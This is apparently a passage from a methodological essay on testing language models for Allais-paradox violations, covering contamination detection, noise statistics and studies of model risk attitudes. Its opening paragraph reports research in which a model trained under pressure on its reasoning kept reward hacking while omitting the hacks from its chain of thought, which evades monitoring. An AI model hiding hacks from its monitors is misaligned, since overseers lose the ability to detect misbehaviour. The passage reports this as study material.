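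In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, language about hacking became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Someone who tracked hacking by searching for related terms would therefore have wrongly concluded that it was declining.

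The run was small and not part of any production model, and developers have no obvious reason to penalize a mention of Allais, so the 36.4% doesn't estimate how often models silently recognize the paradox. The 11.2% of hacks that the model left out of its reasoning at the beginning of training is more relevant, because the penalty could not yet have had much effect. A model should be able to leave out that it recognizes a problem more easily than it can leave out a hack, since it doesn't need to write down the name of a paradox to work out an answer.

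Models also differ in how much control they have over their reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro still has stronger control than any current model on CoTControl, a benchmark of this ability, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the benchmark did not yet exist. So if one model mentions Allais less often than another, it is not necessarily less contaminated.

### Paraphrases and indirect references

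Another check is whether performance drops as the wording moves further from the published text. Reddy and Karmakar did this with 100 MMLU questions. For each question, GPT-4o wrote a paraphrase and an indirect version that described key people or things by an associated fact instead of naming them.

| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Indirect reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 67.7% | 59.4% |
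| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9% | 46.9% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 33.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 57.3% | 61.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.1% | 63.5% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3% | 69.8% | 68.8% |
| Average | 61.5% | 56.4% | 54.5% |

Scores dropped by an average of 5.1 points on the paraphrases and 7.0 on the indirect references, but the models varied widely. Llama and Qwen lost over 13 points on both versions, while GPT-4o gained almost 9 on the paraphrases, which memory of the originals cannot explain. GPT-4o may do better on its own wording, or the gain may be noise. The averages are also uncertain. The breakdown by subject gives 66.0% for the original questions instead of 61.5%, which would make the drop for indirect references 11.5 points.

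DeepSeek-R1 scored 29.2% on the originals, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and never restored a masked word exactly. Reddy and Karmakar interpret this pattern as an unusual form of memory. A simpler explanation is that their script often failed to extract answers from a model that writes long reasoning first. Reading some of the raw responses before interpreting such a result would help catch this kind of failure.

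An indirect version of an Allais problem could replace "$1 million" with "the price of a large house in an expensive city" and "$5 million" with "five times as much". This removes the familiar figures but makes the stakes vaguer, and a model may answer differently because the description suggests a smaller prize. A change in the answers could therefore come from recall of the original problem, sensitivity to wording or a real change in the stakes.

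If the answers stay the same across all the versions, they probably do not depend on the exact text. The model may still have recognized every version, or applied the usual answer or the rule without recognizing a particular source.

### Statistical detection of contaminated variants

In *DVD*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) study variant contamination, which occurs when the training data contains a problem that is logically equivalent to the test item but differs on the surface. Their variants replace people or objects, change the setting or the numbers, or rearrange the narrative, much as a tester would to disguise an Allais problem. By this definition, every disguised variant of the Allais problem is contaminated, because the model has almost certainly read the canonical version. Writing a completely new item can make the connection to that version harder for the model to use, but it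 cannot prevent this kind of contamination.

Liang and colleagues trained open models on rewritten versions of mathematics and general reasoning questions. The models' accuracy on the original questions rose considerably, although the exact text was never in their training data. Detectors based on familiar wording or unusually confident predictions gave unstable results.

Their own detector measures how much a model's responses vary. The tester samples N responses to the same prompt, with some randomness in the choice of words. For each response, the tester adds up the k lowest log probabilities that the model assigned to words or word fragments, then divides the sum by the length of the response. The score is the variance of this quantity over the N responses. The idea is that a model with a relevant memory sometimes follows it and sometimes doesn't, which produces two kinds of response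 and a large variance. On one of the two datasets, the method separated contaminated from clean items better than the strongest alternative by up to 0.22, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The formula also shows where the method could fail. If the model follows its memory in a share π of responses, the difference between the two kinds of response contributes

π(1 − π)(μ_M − μ_U)²

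to the variance, where μ_M and μ_U are the averages with and without memory. This is largest when π is one half. At π = 0.95, it is only about a fifth as large, and at π = 1 it disappears. A model that recalls the canonical Allais problem every time could therefore look clean, so a low score proves little for such a famous problem.

A high score is also ambiguous, because a model that is nearly indifferent between the safe and the risky option may write a cautious argument in some runs and a calculation in others without any memory of the problem. This is less likely in mathematics, where there is usually one right answer. The tester can compare the variance on the Allais variant with the variance on ordinary gambles where the model's choices are equally divided. If it is much higher on the Allais variant, memory becomes a better explanation.

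The method needs the probabilities of individual words, which many commercial services do not provide. Liang and colleagues tested it only on open models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters that they had contaminated themselves, so its accuracy on a large commercial model is unknown.

### Comparing recognized with unrecognized runs

Runs in which a model mentions Allais can have matching answers more often than the other runs, for example 86% of the time against 57%, even when recognition has no effect. This comparison alone therefore can't show that recognition makes the model more consistent.

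Suppose a model sometimes reasons at length and sometimes briefly. Its answers match 90% of the time when it reasons at length and 50% of the time when it reasons briefly, whether or not it recognizes the problem. Longer reasoning also gives it more chances to mention Allais.

| | Mentions Allais | Does not mention Allais |
|---|---|---|
| Long runs | 80 | 20 |
| Short runs | 10 | 90 |
| Matching answers | 77 of 90 (86%) | 63 of 110 (57%) |

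The length of the reasoning causes the whole difference. Inconsistency could also lead to recognition, rather than the reverse, if a model first notices that its two answers conflict and only then remembers that a famous paradox has this form.

Silent recognition can have the opposite effect and make a real influence look too small. For example, a model might recognize the problem in 100 runs, with 90% of its answers matching, and fail to recognize it in another 100, with 50% matching. If it mentions Allais in only half of the runs where it recognizes the problem, the other half are counted in the comparison group and raise that group's match rate from 50% to 63%. The apparent effect is then 27 percentage points instead of 40.

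Discarding the runs in which the model recognized the problem does not solve these difficulties. In the example with long and short runs, this would leave mostly short ones, and the tester would conclude that the model is less consistent than it normally is. It is better to keep every run and report how often the model recognized each version.

The ideal test would compare two copies of a model, one trained with the Allais literature and one without it. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, did something similar for individual documents. They trained 400 small models per dataset, each on a random quarter of the documents, and measured how much better models predicted a document when they had been trained on it. The difference was generally small for texts with many near-copies, because removing one copy leaves the others in place.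 For Allais, developers would have to remove every discussion of the paradox and retrain a large model, which an outside tester cannot do.

A tester can randomly assign each run a version of the problem and decide at random whether the prompt names the paradox. Bose's experiments test these two features in combination. Naming the Asch experiment raised conformity in gpt-oss-120b to 83.3% on the textbook task but only to 39.2% on an equivalent task with invented strings of symbols. With an added instruction to be cooperative and value group harmony, the figures were 96.7% and 85.8%. Llama 3.3 70B, given the same instruction and the name, conformed in 46.2% of textbook trials and 3.8% of invented ones, so its behavior seems to depend much more on whether the task is familiar.

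An Allais test could give the model the original problem and a disguised variant, each with and without a sentence naming the paradox. If naming the paradox changes the model's answers on the variant but not on the original, the model may have recognized the original unaided. If it changes neither, the model may have recognized both, or recognition may not affect its choices.

The name can also act as an instruction. A model given the prompt "this is a replication of the Allais experiment" may respond as if asked to behave like a typical participant. Bose suggests testing such explanations with incorrect labels but has not yet done so. The look-alike would suit such a test for Allais. If a model chooses S1 and R2 on the unlabeled look-alike but switches to a matching pair when the prompt calls it the Allais paradox, the name has changed the model's answer to a problem where the rule does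 not apply.

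## Running the test and separating violations from noise

A model asked the same question a hundred times may choose S1 in some runs and R1 in others, so a single pair of answers is weak evidence about its preferences. The tester must estimate how often the model picks the safer option in each question and decide whether noise could explain the difference between the two rates. Several common testing shortcuts can create or hide such a difference.

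### The procedure

The tester should ask the two questions in separate sessions, with any memory feature turned off. If both appear in one conversation, the model can compare them, as Savage did, and adjust its second answer to match the first. The test would then measure whether the model can keep two visible answers consistent. The tester should also mix runs of the two questions in random order. If every run of the first question comes before every run of the second, an unannounced model update in between could look like a violation.

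Half of the runs should list the safer option first. Suppose a model ignores the gambles and picks the first option 70% of the time. If S1 is listed first in its pair and S2 second in its pair, the safe shares will be 70% and 30%, which looks like a large Allais effect. If the safer option is always first, the same model will appear consistently risk-averse. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, tested 20 models on choices between gambles. Changing the order hardly affected the reasoning models, but it strongly affected the conversational ones, which had no special training in mathematical reasoning. Reporting the results for each order is also useful, because a model that always picks the first option will have a safe share of 50% across the two orders.

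Labels should be neutral. "Safe" and "risky" reveal which option suits a cautious agent, and the letters A to D may trigger associations with the literature. Two other arbitrary letters are better, as long as the tester swaps them independently of the order in which the options appear. Otherwise, the tester can't distinguish a preference for one letter from a preference for one position. Two option orders and two letter assignments make four prompts per question.

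Both Allais questions need to run at the same reasoning setting, because a difference in setting alone could change the answers. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, a 2026 experiment published on the forum LessWrong, compared four models' choices between gambles with the prices they put on those gambles. Choices and prices disagreed in 48.4% of cases at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest. Asking for an explanation can also affect the answers. Ge and colleagues found that models usually followed expected value more closely when the prompt asked for a one-sentence justification than when it asked for none or for a mathematical one.

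The same goes for temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering it to get rid of noise, and in an Allais test doing so can exaggerate or hide the difference between the shares choosing S1 and S2. A model that answers in one word might normally choose S1 in 62% of runs and S2 in 41%. At a temperature of zero it always gives the likelier answer, so the shares become 100% and 0%. If the normal shares were 95% and 60%, both would become 100% and a real difference would disappear.

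The tester also needs a rule for refusals and unreadable answers before seeing any results. Ge and colleagues kept the raw output, marked these runs as invalid and calculated shares from the valid runs. That works when few answers are missing, but refusals can bias the comparison. If a model would choose the safer option in 50 of 100 runs on both questions, but refuses in 20 of the runs where it would have gambled on the first, the safe share is 50 out of 80, or 62.5%, on the first question and 50% on the second. Asking again until the model answers produces the same bias. A better check is to calculate the difference twice, first counting missing answers as safe on the first question and risky on the second, which gives the largest possible difference, and then the reverse, which gives the smallest. If the conclusion holds both times, the missing answers do not affect it. A limit on output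 length can also produce missing answers by cutting off the runs in which the model reasons longest.

Finally, the test needs the extra pairs mentioned earlier, in which one gamble is plainly better. One pair could offer R1 against a copy of R1 with the top prize cut from $5 million to $4 million. This question is as long as the real ones but has only one sensible answer. If a model gets it wrong nearly every time, the scoring script may have swapped the labels. Without these pairs, random answers and scoring errors can both be mistaken for violations of independence.

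### How noise produces violations

Suppose a model picks the safer option with probability s on both questions, independently each time. It gives the Allais pattern with probability s(1 − s) and the reverse pattern with the same probability, so the share of pairs that break the axiom is

2s(1 − s).

At s = 0.5 this is 50%. At s = 0.235 it is 36%, the same as the average violation rate that Puutio and Do reported for four models. At s = 0.05 it is under 10%, so a low violation rate may mean only that the model nearly always gambles.

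Noise of this kind produces the two inconsistent patterns equally often, so the quantity to test is the difference between them. Every pair of answers that contains S1 is either safe-safe or the Allais pattern, and every pair that contains S2 is either safe-safe or the reverse pattern. Subtracting one share from the other cancels the safe-safe pairs:

share choosing S1 − share choosing S2 = Allais share − reverse share.

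In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) use this difference to reanalyze earlier experiments on people. It suits models particularly well because the tester doesn't have to match answers from separate sessions. As in the digital-twin results, the difference is also the smallest possible violation rate. With safe shares of 62% and 41%, at least 21% of pairs must break the axiom, while matching answers at random gives 52%.

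A model can have an average difference of zero and still be inconsistent. It could give the Allais pattern on one wording and the reverse on another, and the two would cancel out.

### A worked example

Suppose a tester runs each question 100 times, on a disguised variant and on the canonical problem, with these invented results.

| Problem | Chose S1 | Chose S2 | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
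| Variant | 62 of 100 | 41 of 100 | 0.21 | 0.069 |
| Original | 5 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 0.01 | 0.029 |
| Variant minus original | – | – | 0.20 | 0.075 |

The standard error measures how much a result would typically vary if the tester repeated the same runs. For the difference between two shares s₁ and s₂, with n runs each, it is

√[s₁(1 − s₁)/n + s₂(1 − s₂)/n].

For the variant, the standard error is √(0.002356 + 0.002419), or 0.069. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 0.07 to 0.35, so noise in the runs is unlikely to explain the gap. To compare the two problems, the tester subtracts one difference from the other and combines the standard errors, which gives √(0.069² + 0.029²) = 0.075. The 95% interval for the result runs from about 0.05 to 0.35.

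The model almost always gambled on the original problem. It chose S1 only five times, so the difference there could not have exceeded 0.05. The results therefore don't establish that the model shows the Allais pattern only when it doesn't recognize the problem.

Comparing odds instead of shares shows that the shared outcome may have affected the model just as strongly on both problems. On the variant, the odds of choosing S1 (62 to 38) were 2.3 times the odds of choosing S2 (41 to 59). On the original, the ratio was 1.3. The first ratio is 1.9 times the second, but with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 8. These results support an Allais pattern on the variant and leave the original undecided. With 1,000 runs per question and the same shares, that 95% interval would narrow to 1.2 to 2.9.

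Testers should fix the number of runs in advance. When the safe shares are near one half, detecting a difference of 0.10 between two questions with the usual 80% chance of success takes about 390 runs per question. Detecting a change of 0.10 in that difference from one problem to another takes about 785 runs for each of the four questions.

### Why the test needs many items

The standard errors in the example describe what would happen if the tester asked exactly the same questions again. They do not cover what would happen with new payoffs or a new setting. Miller separates these two sources of uncertainty, and the same split applies to the Allais difference. Call a set of payoffs and probabilities, with all its wordings and option orders, an item family. With n families and K runs per question in each, the standard error of the average difference is

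√[(τ² + v/K)/n],

where τ is the standard deviation of the true differences across families and v is the noise from single runs. Extra runs shrink only v/K. The table takes v = 0.4775 from the variant above and assumes that τ is 0.15.

| Families | Runs per question | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 0.165 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.152 |
| 25 | 4 | 200 | 0.075 |
| 25 | 100 | 5,000 | 0.033 |

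Spreading 200 runs over 25 families works far better than doing 2,000 runs on one family. Four runs per question are just enough to use each combination of order and labels once.

Mind the (DH) Gap tested 20 models on only three basic pairs of gambles. To check the results, Ge and colleagues used the choice rates they had observed to simulate new answers to the same questions. The split between reasoning and conversational models held up (p < 0.001). This rules out noise in the runs, but it doesn't show how the models would behave on other gambles.

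Prompts from the same family are not independent evidence, so the analysis should treat each family as one unit. The simplest method calculates one difference per family and gets the standard error from the variation among those differences. Another repeatedly draws whole families at random, with replacement, and recalculates the average each time. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, uses the second method for repeated answers, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses it for paraphrases of one question.

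Ignoring the grouping can make results look much more precise than they are. Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one on a reading test with several questions about each passage, and almost twice the naive one on a mathematics test that repeats each question in several languages. *A Calibrated Instrument* also cites a 2026 finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If the 0.069 above were too small by that much, the correct figure would be between 0.115 and 0.173, and the difference of 0.21 would no longer be statistically significant.

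Only one canonical problem exists, so the tester cannot average over many originals but can check whether the original stands out among the variants. If the true differences on variants average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.15, about one new variant in ten would have a difference of 0.01 or less, so an original with that result would not stand out.

The choice of families also affects the average. In the human experiments that McGranaghan and colleagues reanalyzed, the Allais share was 17.4 points above the reverse share at Allais's own probabilities and 3.1 points below it at other probabilities. A model that copied people perfectly could therefore show an average difference close to zero over a mixed set of items, so the tester should report families with different probabilities separately.

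More comparisons also raise the chance of a false positive. If the tester runs eight independent checks, one for each version of a problem, at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 34%. Holm's method, which evalci applies, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/8, the next with 0.05/7 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

### Why common-ratio results are harder to read

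Choices are usually noisier when the options are close in value. A standard way to describe this is the logistic formula

probability of the safer choice = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ),

where g is the expected utility of the safer option minus that of the riskier one, measured in units of noise. The second pair in Kahneman and Tversky's common-ratio problem divides the winning probabilities by four, which also divides g by four. If g is 2 in the first pair, the agent chooses S1 88% of the time. In the second pair g is 0.5, and the agent chooses S2 62% of the time. Independent answers at these rates would show the Allais pattern in 33% of pairs and the reverse in only 7%. Yet the agent values every gamble by its expected utility and prefers the safer option both times.

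The bias can also go the other way. If g is −2 in the first pair, the safe shares are 12% and 38%, which looks like a reverse effect.

When a language model chooses between two single-word answers at the standard temperature, its choice follows this formula exactly, with g as the difference between the scores it gives the two words. Nobody has shown that these scores track expected utility, but a tester cannot assume that they don't.

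A common-consequence problem avoids the difficulty because changing the shared outcome does not change the difference in expected utility, so equal noise produces equal safe shares. But the noise may differ between the pairs. R1 has three possible outcomes and no other option has more than two, so a model might evaluate the first pair less reliably. If the noise in that pair were twice as large, its g would fall from 2 to 1 and the safe shares would be 73% and 88%. The model would then show a reverse pattern without violating expected utility.

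### The dispute over choices and valuations

Economists disagree about how to deal with this bias in experiments on people. In *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (2024), McGranaghan and colleagues proposed replacing choices with valuations. In the problem above, a person would first name the sure amount they value as much as an 80% chance of $4,000. They would then name the amount for which a 25% chance is worth as much to them as a 20% chance of $4,000. Expected utility theory requires the two amounts to be equal. If errors in the stated amounts average out to zero, the difference between the averages is a fair test. McGranaghan and colleagues found no systematic common-ratio preference among 900 participants.

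Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that the errors need not average out. For an agent with square-root utility, an 80% chance of $100 has an expected utility of 8, so the right answer is $64. If noise adds or subtracts 1.5 units of utility with equal probability, the stated amounts are $90.25 and $42.25, which average $66.25. In the scaled-down task, the same noise has four times the effect on utility because the agent divides by the 25% chance. The stated amounts are then $196 and $4, which average $100. The averages differ widely even though the agent obeys expected utility and the noise is symmetric. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that, with suitable noise and enough risk aversion, almost any pair of averages can arise this way.

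They prefer to keep paired choices but demand stronger evidence. They count a common-ratio effect only when a majority chooses S1 in the first pair and a majority chooses R2 in the second. The agent with safe shares of 88% and 62% counts as consistent because it mostly chose the safe option in both pairs. Kahneman and Tversky's participants show the effect, since 80% chose S1 and 65% chose R2. Of 143 earlier experimental designs, 41% show the effect by this standard and 7% show its reverse. In the choices that McGranaghan and colleagues collected, both figures are 10%.

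Part of the disagreement is therefore about which gambles to use. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated an agent that distorts probabilities in a way known to cause the effect, and tested it on 3,645 combinations of payoffs and probabilities. Its preferences reversed in only 10.5% of them, and in all of those the expected values of S1 and R1 were fairly close. A majority test can easily miss a real violation if the item is far from the point where the agent would switch.

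Shubatt and Yang (2026) partly defend valuations in *Valuations Under Tradeoff Complexity*. They had 252 people value the same gambles in four formats, and each format produced a different typical ranking, which is a problem for valuations in general. But in their model, the difference between two valuations is still informative if both tasks are equally hard, and they conclude that McGranaghan and colleagues' paired tasks meet this condition.

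A third approach uses response times. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues had 115 students make each of 18 choices 11 times. On the pairs used to test the two effects, students chose the same option all 11 times in only 42% of cases. The researchers inferred a preference only if, for every response-time cutoff, the student had chosen one option more often than the other within that time. Under this rule, mean-zero noise in the comparison of utilities can't account for the preference. The common-ratio effect remained in all three problems and the common-consequence effect in two of three. A tester can't simply apply this method to models, because their response times depend on server load and on how much text they write.

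Paired choices on common-consequence items are the best main test for models, because asking for valuations would introduce another inconsistency. The four models in the LessWrong experiment often priced gambles in a way that contradicted their choices, even at their highest reasoning settings. The majority test is stricter and makes a useful second check. The variant in the worked example nominally passes it, with majorities for S1 (62%) and R2 (59%). But a model with no preference in the second pair would produce a split at least as uneven as 41 to 59 about 9% of the time, so the evidence for a true reversal is weaker than the evidence for a difference between the shares.

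## Results from gambles outside the textbooks

No published study appears to have given the same models both the 1953 problems and matched variants, so nobody has directly measured how much recall contributes to their answers. Such comparisons exist for famous problems that have a correct answer. In one, Avena and colleagues found that disguising the problems cut accuracy by over 20%. The evidence on the Allais problems is indirect and comes mostly from gambles that models are unlikely to have seen. Much of it suggests that recent models compare expected values, which they can do without remembering the paradox.

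### Tests of the independence axiom

*Sparks of Rationality* has the most explicit test. The researchers wrote their own questions for four axioms: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Continuity requires a middling outcome to be worth exactly as much as some mixture of a better and a worse one. To test independence, the researchers asked the model to choose between two options, then mixed both with the same third option and asked again. In their sample question, option A is a 67% chance of $30 and a 33% chance of $10, while option B is a 67% chance of $20 and a 33% chance of $10. The score is the share of cases in which the model's preference stays the same after the mixing. Models scored higher when they reasoned before answering. The paper gives the scores for each axiom only as a chart.

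This sample question is much easier than an Allais problem. Option A offers a better prize than B at the same odds, so anyone who likes money prefers A both before and after the mixing. A person who chooses S1 and R2 on Allais's gambles would still pass this question. The prompt also told the model to maximize its monetary gain, because the researchers needed to know its ranking of the options in advance. A model that obeys will compare expected values, which always satisfy independence. A high score therefore shows that the model reliably follows the instruction but reveals little about its own preferences.

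Leaving the instruction out causes a different problem. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, whether it preferred $20 or $30, most of its reasoning was about whether an AI that cannot receive money should answer "Indifferent". It eventually chose the $30.

In a separate task with no stated goal, the same model chose between a sure amount and a gamble with a winning chance between 30% and 70%. With reasoning turned on, it switched sharply between the two options at the point where their expected values were equal. But when the prompt asked the model to act afraid, it almost never gambled, and when the prompt asked it to act angry, it gambled even when the gamble had the lower expected value.

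Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) ran a more demanding test in *Instructed to Bias*, using 840 prompts based on Kahneman and Tversky's common-ratio problem. The prompts varied the prizes (from $2,400 to $5,000), the wording (three main versions), the format of the probabilities and the order of the options. The bias score is the share of answers that pick the safer option when it is certain, minus the share that pick it when both options are unlikely to pay out. This is the S1 minus S2 difference that an Allais test should report.

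| Model family | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.00 | 0.24 (text-davinci-002), 0.67 (text-davinci-003) |
| T5 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.03 | 0.29 |

Instruction-tuned models, which are trained on examples of requests and good responses, scored higher than untuned ones in all three families, though the increase for T5 was not statistically significant. Text-davinci-003 was also trained with human feedback. In a separate run with one example of the answer format in the prompt, text-davinci-003 scored 0.43 and GPT-4 scored 0.20.

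The score of 0.67 is hard to dismiss. It requires at least 67% of answers to the first pair to be S1 and at most 33% of answers to the second to be S2, so the majority choice reversed. The smaller scores are less convincing, because noise alone can produce a gap on common-ratio problems. Under the logistic formula from the previous section, an agent that obeys expected utility can show a gap of up to about 0.27 when the second pair divides the winning chances by four. GPT-4's score of 0.20 is within that range. The instruction-tuned models gave their most likely answer each time, so the noise here would come from differences in wording and order between prompts.

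Low scores before tuning don't prove consistency either. In another of the paper's tasks, the original GPT-3 picked the last option almost every time. A model that did this here would score zero, because the options appear in both orders. The untuned Mistral model's score also rose from 0.03 to 0.31 when the prompt included examples of the format, so the tendency seems to have existed before instruction tuning. The follow-up *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) supports this. It swapped instruction data between models and found that patterns across more than 30 biases depended mainly on the pretrained model.

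Even with different prizes, the model could still be recalling the usual human preference for certainty. But text-davinci-003 is the same model that chose R1 and then S2 on Allais's own questions in the 2023 workshop paper, so it leaned one way on a famous common-consequence problem and strongly the other way on varied common-ratio problems. A single stored human answer cannot explain both results, though the comparison is weak because the prompts and the type of problem both differed.

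Two older projects are mainly of historical interest. In a 2023 pilot study by Tang and Kejriwal, many of ChatGPT's choices between bets broke at least one axiom of expected utility, and it sometimes failed on simple bets but succeeded on more complex ones. Raman, Lundy and colleagues (2024) divided economic rationality into 64 elements for their benchmark *STEER* and tested 14 models.

The newer paper *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports that models do worst on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is easy to confuse with the independence axiom that Allais's questions test. Under the independence of irrelevant alternatives, adding a third option should not change the choice between the first two. A model can break this rule and still give matching answers to Allais's questions.

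### Gambles close to the classics

Ge and colleagues gave 360 people and 20 models gambles that resemble the textbook ones without copying them. The table shows the three basic pairs. The last column gives the exponent a above which an agent with utility function xᵃ prefers option A.

| Option A | Option B | Expected values | A preferred above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | $33.00, $32.64 | 0.73 |
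| 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for certain | $4,000, $3,500 | 0.63 |
| 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | $0.70, $0.80 | 1.24 |

Other questions presented the same amounts as losses. Across all conditions, the leading reasoning models' choices correlated at between 0.86 and 1 with those of an agent that maximizes expected value. The correlation was below 0.5 for conversational models and 0.14 for people.

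These results are evidence against one form of recall, in which a model repeats the human answers to similar published problems. Ge and colleagues suggest that people scored so low because the pairs bring out human departures from the theory, so a model that repeated human answers should have resembled the people in the study. None of the leading models had a correlation above 0.42 with them, and the reasoning models generally resembled them less than the conversational ones did.

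The training comparison also points to arithmetic as an explanation. Versions of the open models Qwen and Olmo trained in mathematical reasoning chose much more like the expected-value agent than their conversational counterparts did. This difference could arise without the models having learned more about decision paradoxes.

Three pairs cannot establish that a model is neutral toward risk, because any exponent between 0.73 and 1.24 leads to the same choices as pure expected value. The paper's estimates show how loosely the data constrain the exponent. GPT-5.1 has a fitted exponent of 0.87, but the printed 95% interval runs from 1.28 to 1.35.

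None of the pairs tests independence. The first pair is half of a common-consequence problem that Kahneman and Tversky published, with the prizes of 2,500 and 2,400 divided by 25. The other half is a choice between $96 for certain and a gamble with a 33% chance of $100, a 66% chance of $96 and a 1% chance of nothing. Adding just that question to the existing setup would test all 20 models on an Allais problem.

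Ge and colleagues also replaced the stated probabilities with lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs, a format that looks nothing like a textbook problem. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 stayed close to expected value. The conversational models moved sharply toward the human answers, and most of the open reasoning models moved well away from expected value. However, a short list changes the information the models receive as well as disguising the problem. With 20 draws from each gamble in the first pair, the two averages would be in the wrong order almost half the time.

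### When the setting decides

If a model compares expected values, its choice should be easiest to influence when those values are equal. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, by Kenneth Payne, tested this case with five models. They chose between a sure gain of 0.5 points, a 50% chance of 1 point and a 25% chance of 2 points, which all have an expected value of 0.5 points. The scenarios ranged from a business merger to a border dispute, and each had a gain version and a loss version.

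The effect of the framing varied widely between scenarios. In a sports championship, the models chose the safest option 88.8% of the time when the game was tied and the riskiest one 85.6% of the time when their team was behind. The effect was reversed in a scenario about changing careers, where they chose the safest option 87.2% of the time in the loss version and 41.6% in the gain version.

Payne interprets this as human bias that models have absorbed through language. A simpler explanation for the championship choices is that a coach who only wanted to win could make both without any bias. With two minutes left in a tied game, a guaranteed half-point lead should be enough to win, whereas the gambles may well leave the score level. A team that is 15 points behind will almost certainly lose whatever it does, so it risks little by gambling. The prompt gives outcomes in points, but the outcome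 that matters is winning. A relief-truck version of Allais can have the same problem.

Payne also gave GPT-4o and o3 the decisions as bare mathematics, and both were indifferent every time. He concludes that the bias comes from the language. But the reasoning he quotes from o3 starts from a linear value function, apparently supplied as part of the problem. If so, the problem assumed a risk-neutral decision-maker, and indifference was the correct answer. In one of these runs, o3's reasoning mentioned that the problem resembled prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of human choice, but o3 still answered that it was indifferent.

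In the military scenarios, o3 calculated the expected values correctly about 85% of the time but was still sensitive to the framing. The options had equal expected values, so the calculation could not determine the choice, although Payne describes the result as the story overriding the mathematics. In an Allais test, items with equal expected values, such as the $600 item, will likewise exaggerate the setting's influence on a model that otherwise calculates. Testing whether a story can lead a model to choose against its calculation requires items with a clear difference in expected value.

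### A famous game with one rule changed

The closest published comparison between a famous gamble and an altered version uses the St. Petersburg game, a coin-tossing game posed by Nicholas Bernoulli. In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models for the most they would pay to play and told them to reply with only a number. The prize was $2 if the first head came on the first toss and doubled with every further toss. Most models had reasoning turned off.

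At a temperature of 0.7, 26 of the 28 models made a finite offer, with a median of $10. This resembles what people do. Huang and colleagues then limited the game to 20 tosses, which reduces its expected value from infinity to $21. In this version, 26 models offered the expected value.

The shorter game is strictly worse than the original because it only removes the largest prizes, so nobody should pay more for it. Yet the two sets of results imply that at least 11 models offered $10 or less for the original and about $21 for the shorter game. This violates monotonicity, a more basic rule than independence.

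Recall would explain this well, but a model with no memory of the St. Petersburg game might answer the same way. Discussions of the game nearly always mention that people will pay only a small amount to play, and a model could repeat that for the famous version and calculate an answer for the new one. A model that tried to calculate both would get no finite answer for the original. Because the prompt requires a number, it would have to use some other rule, such as naming a modest sum.

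An unfamiliar gamble with an infinite expected value would help separate these explanations. For example, a spinner could give the player a one-in-three chance of continuing each round, with the prize tripling every time. If models made small offers for this gamble too, the fallback would be the better explanation. If they answered "infinity" or named huge sums, the $10 would be more likely to have come from memory. Huang and colleagues did not run such a control.

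Adding a single figure to the prompt can strongly affect the models' offers. When the prompt said that the player had $100 or $10,000, 13 of the 28 models offered nearly all of that amount. Telling the models to imagine being human had less effect. Of 112 classifications of their behavior, 73 were not human-like and stayed the same. The study took its standard for human behavior from earlier literature because no people answered the same prompts.

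The fallback explanation does not apply to the canonical Allais problem, where every expected value is finite and the differences are large. A model that calculated the $21 has an equally usable answer there.

### Newer models and expected value

The broadest evidence on current models comes from *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organization Rethink Priorities. It measures a model's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the model values as much as a gamble. In the basic item, the model chooses between a 50% chance of 20 tokens, which has an expected value of 10, and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. The model faces each sure amount 50 times, and its certainty equivalent is the point where it switches from the gamble to the sure amount.

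The researchers then changed the prompt in ways that should not matter to an agent with a real attitude to risk. In 37 structural rewrites, they kept the information but expressed it differently, for example by writing "5 in 10 times" instead of "50%". In 31 semantic rewrites, they added a sentence, such as one saying that a financial advisor would review the answer. They also changed the order of the options, the format of the response, and whether the model saw all the sure amounts together or one at a time.

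The table gives the spread of the certainty equivalents, in tokens. For repeated runs, the spread is the standard deviation. For the other rows, it is the largest difference between versions, excluding the most variable fifth of the structural and semantic rewrites.

| What varied | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (repeated runs) | 0.030 | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.312 |
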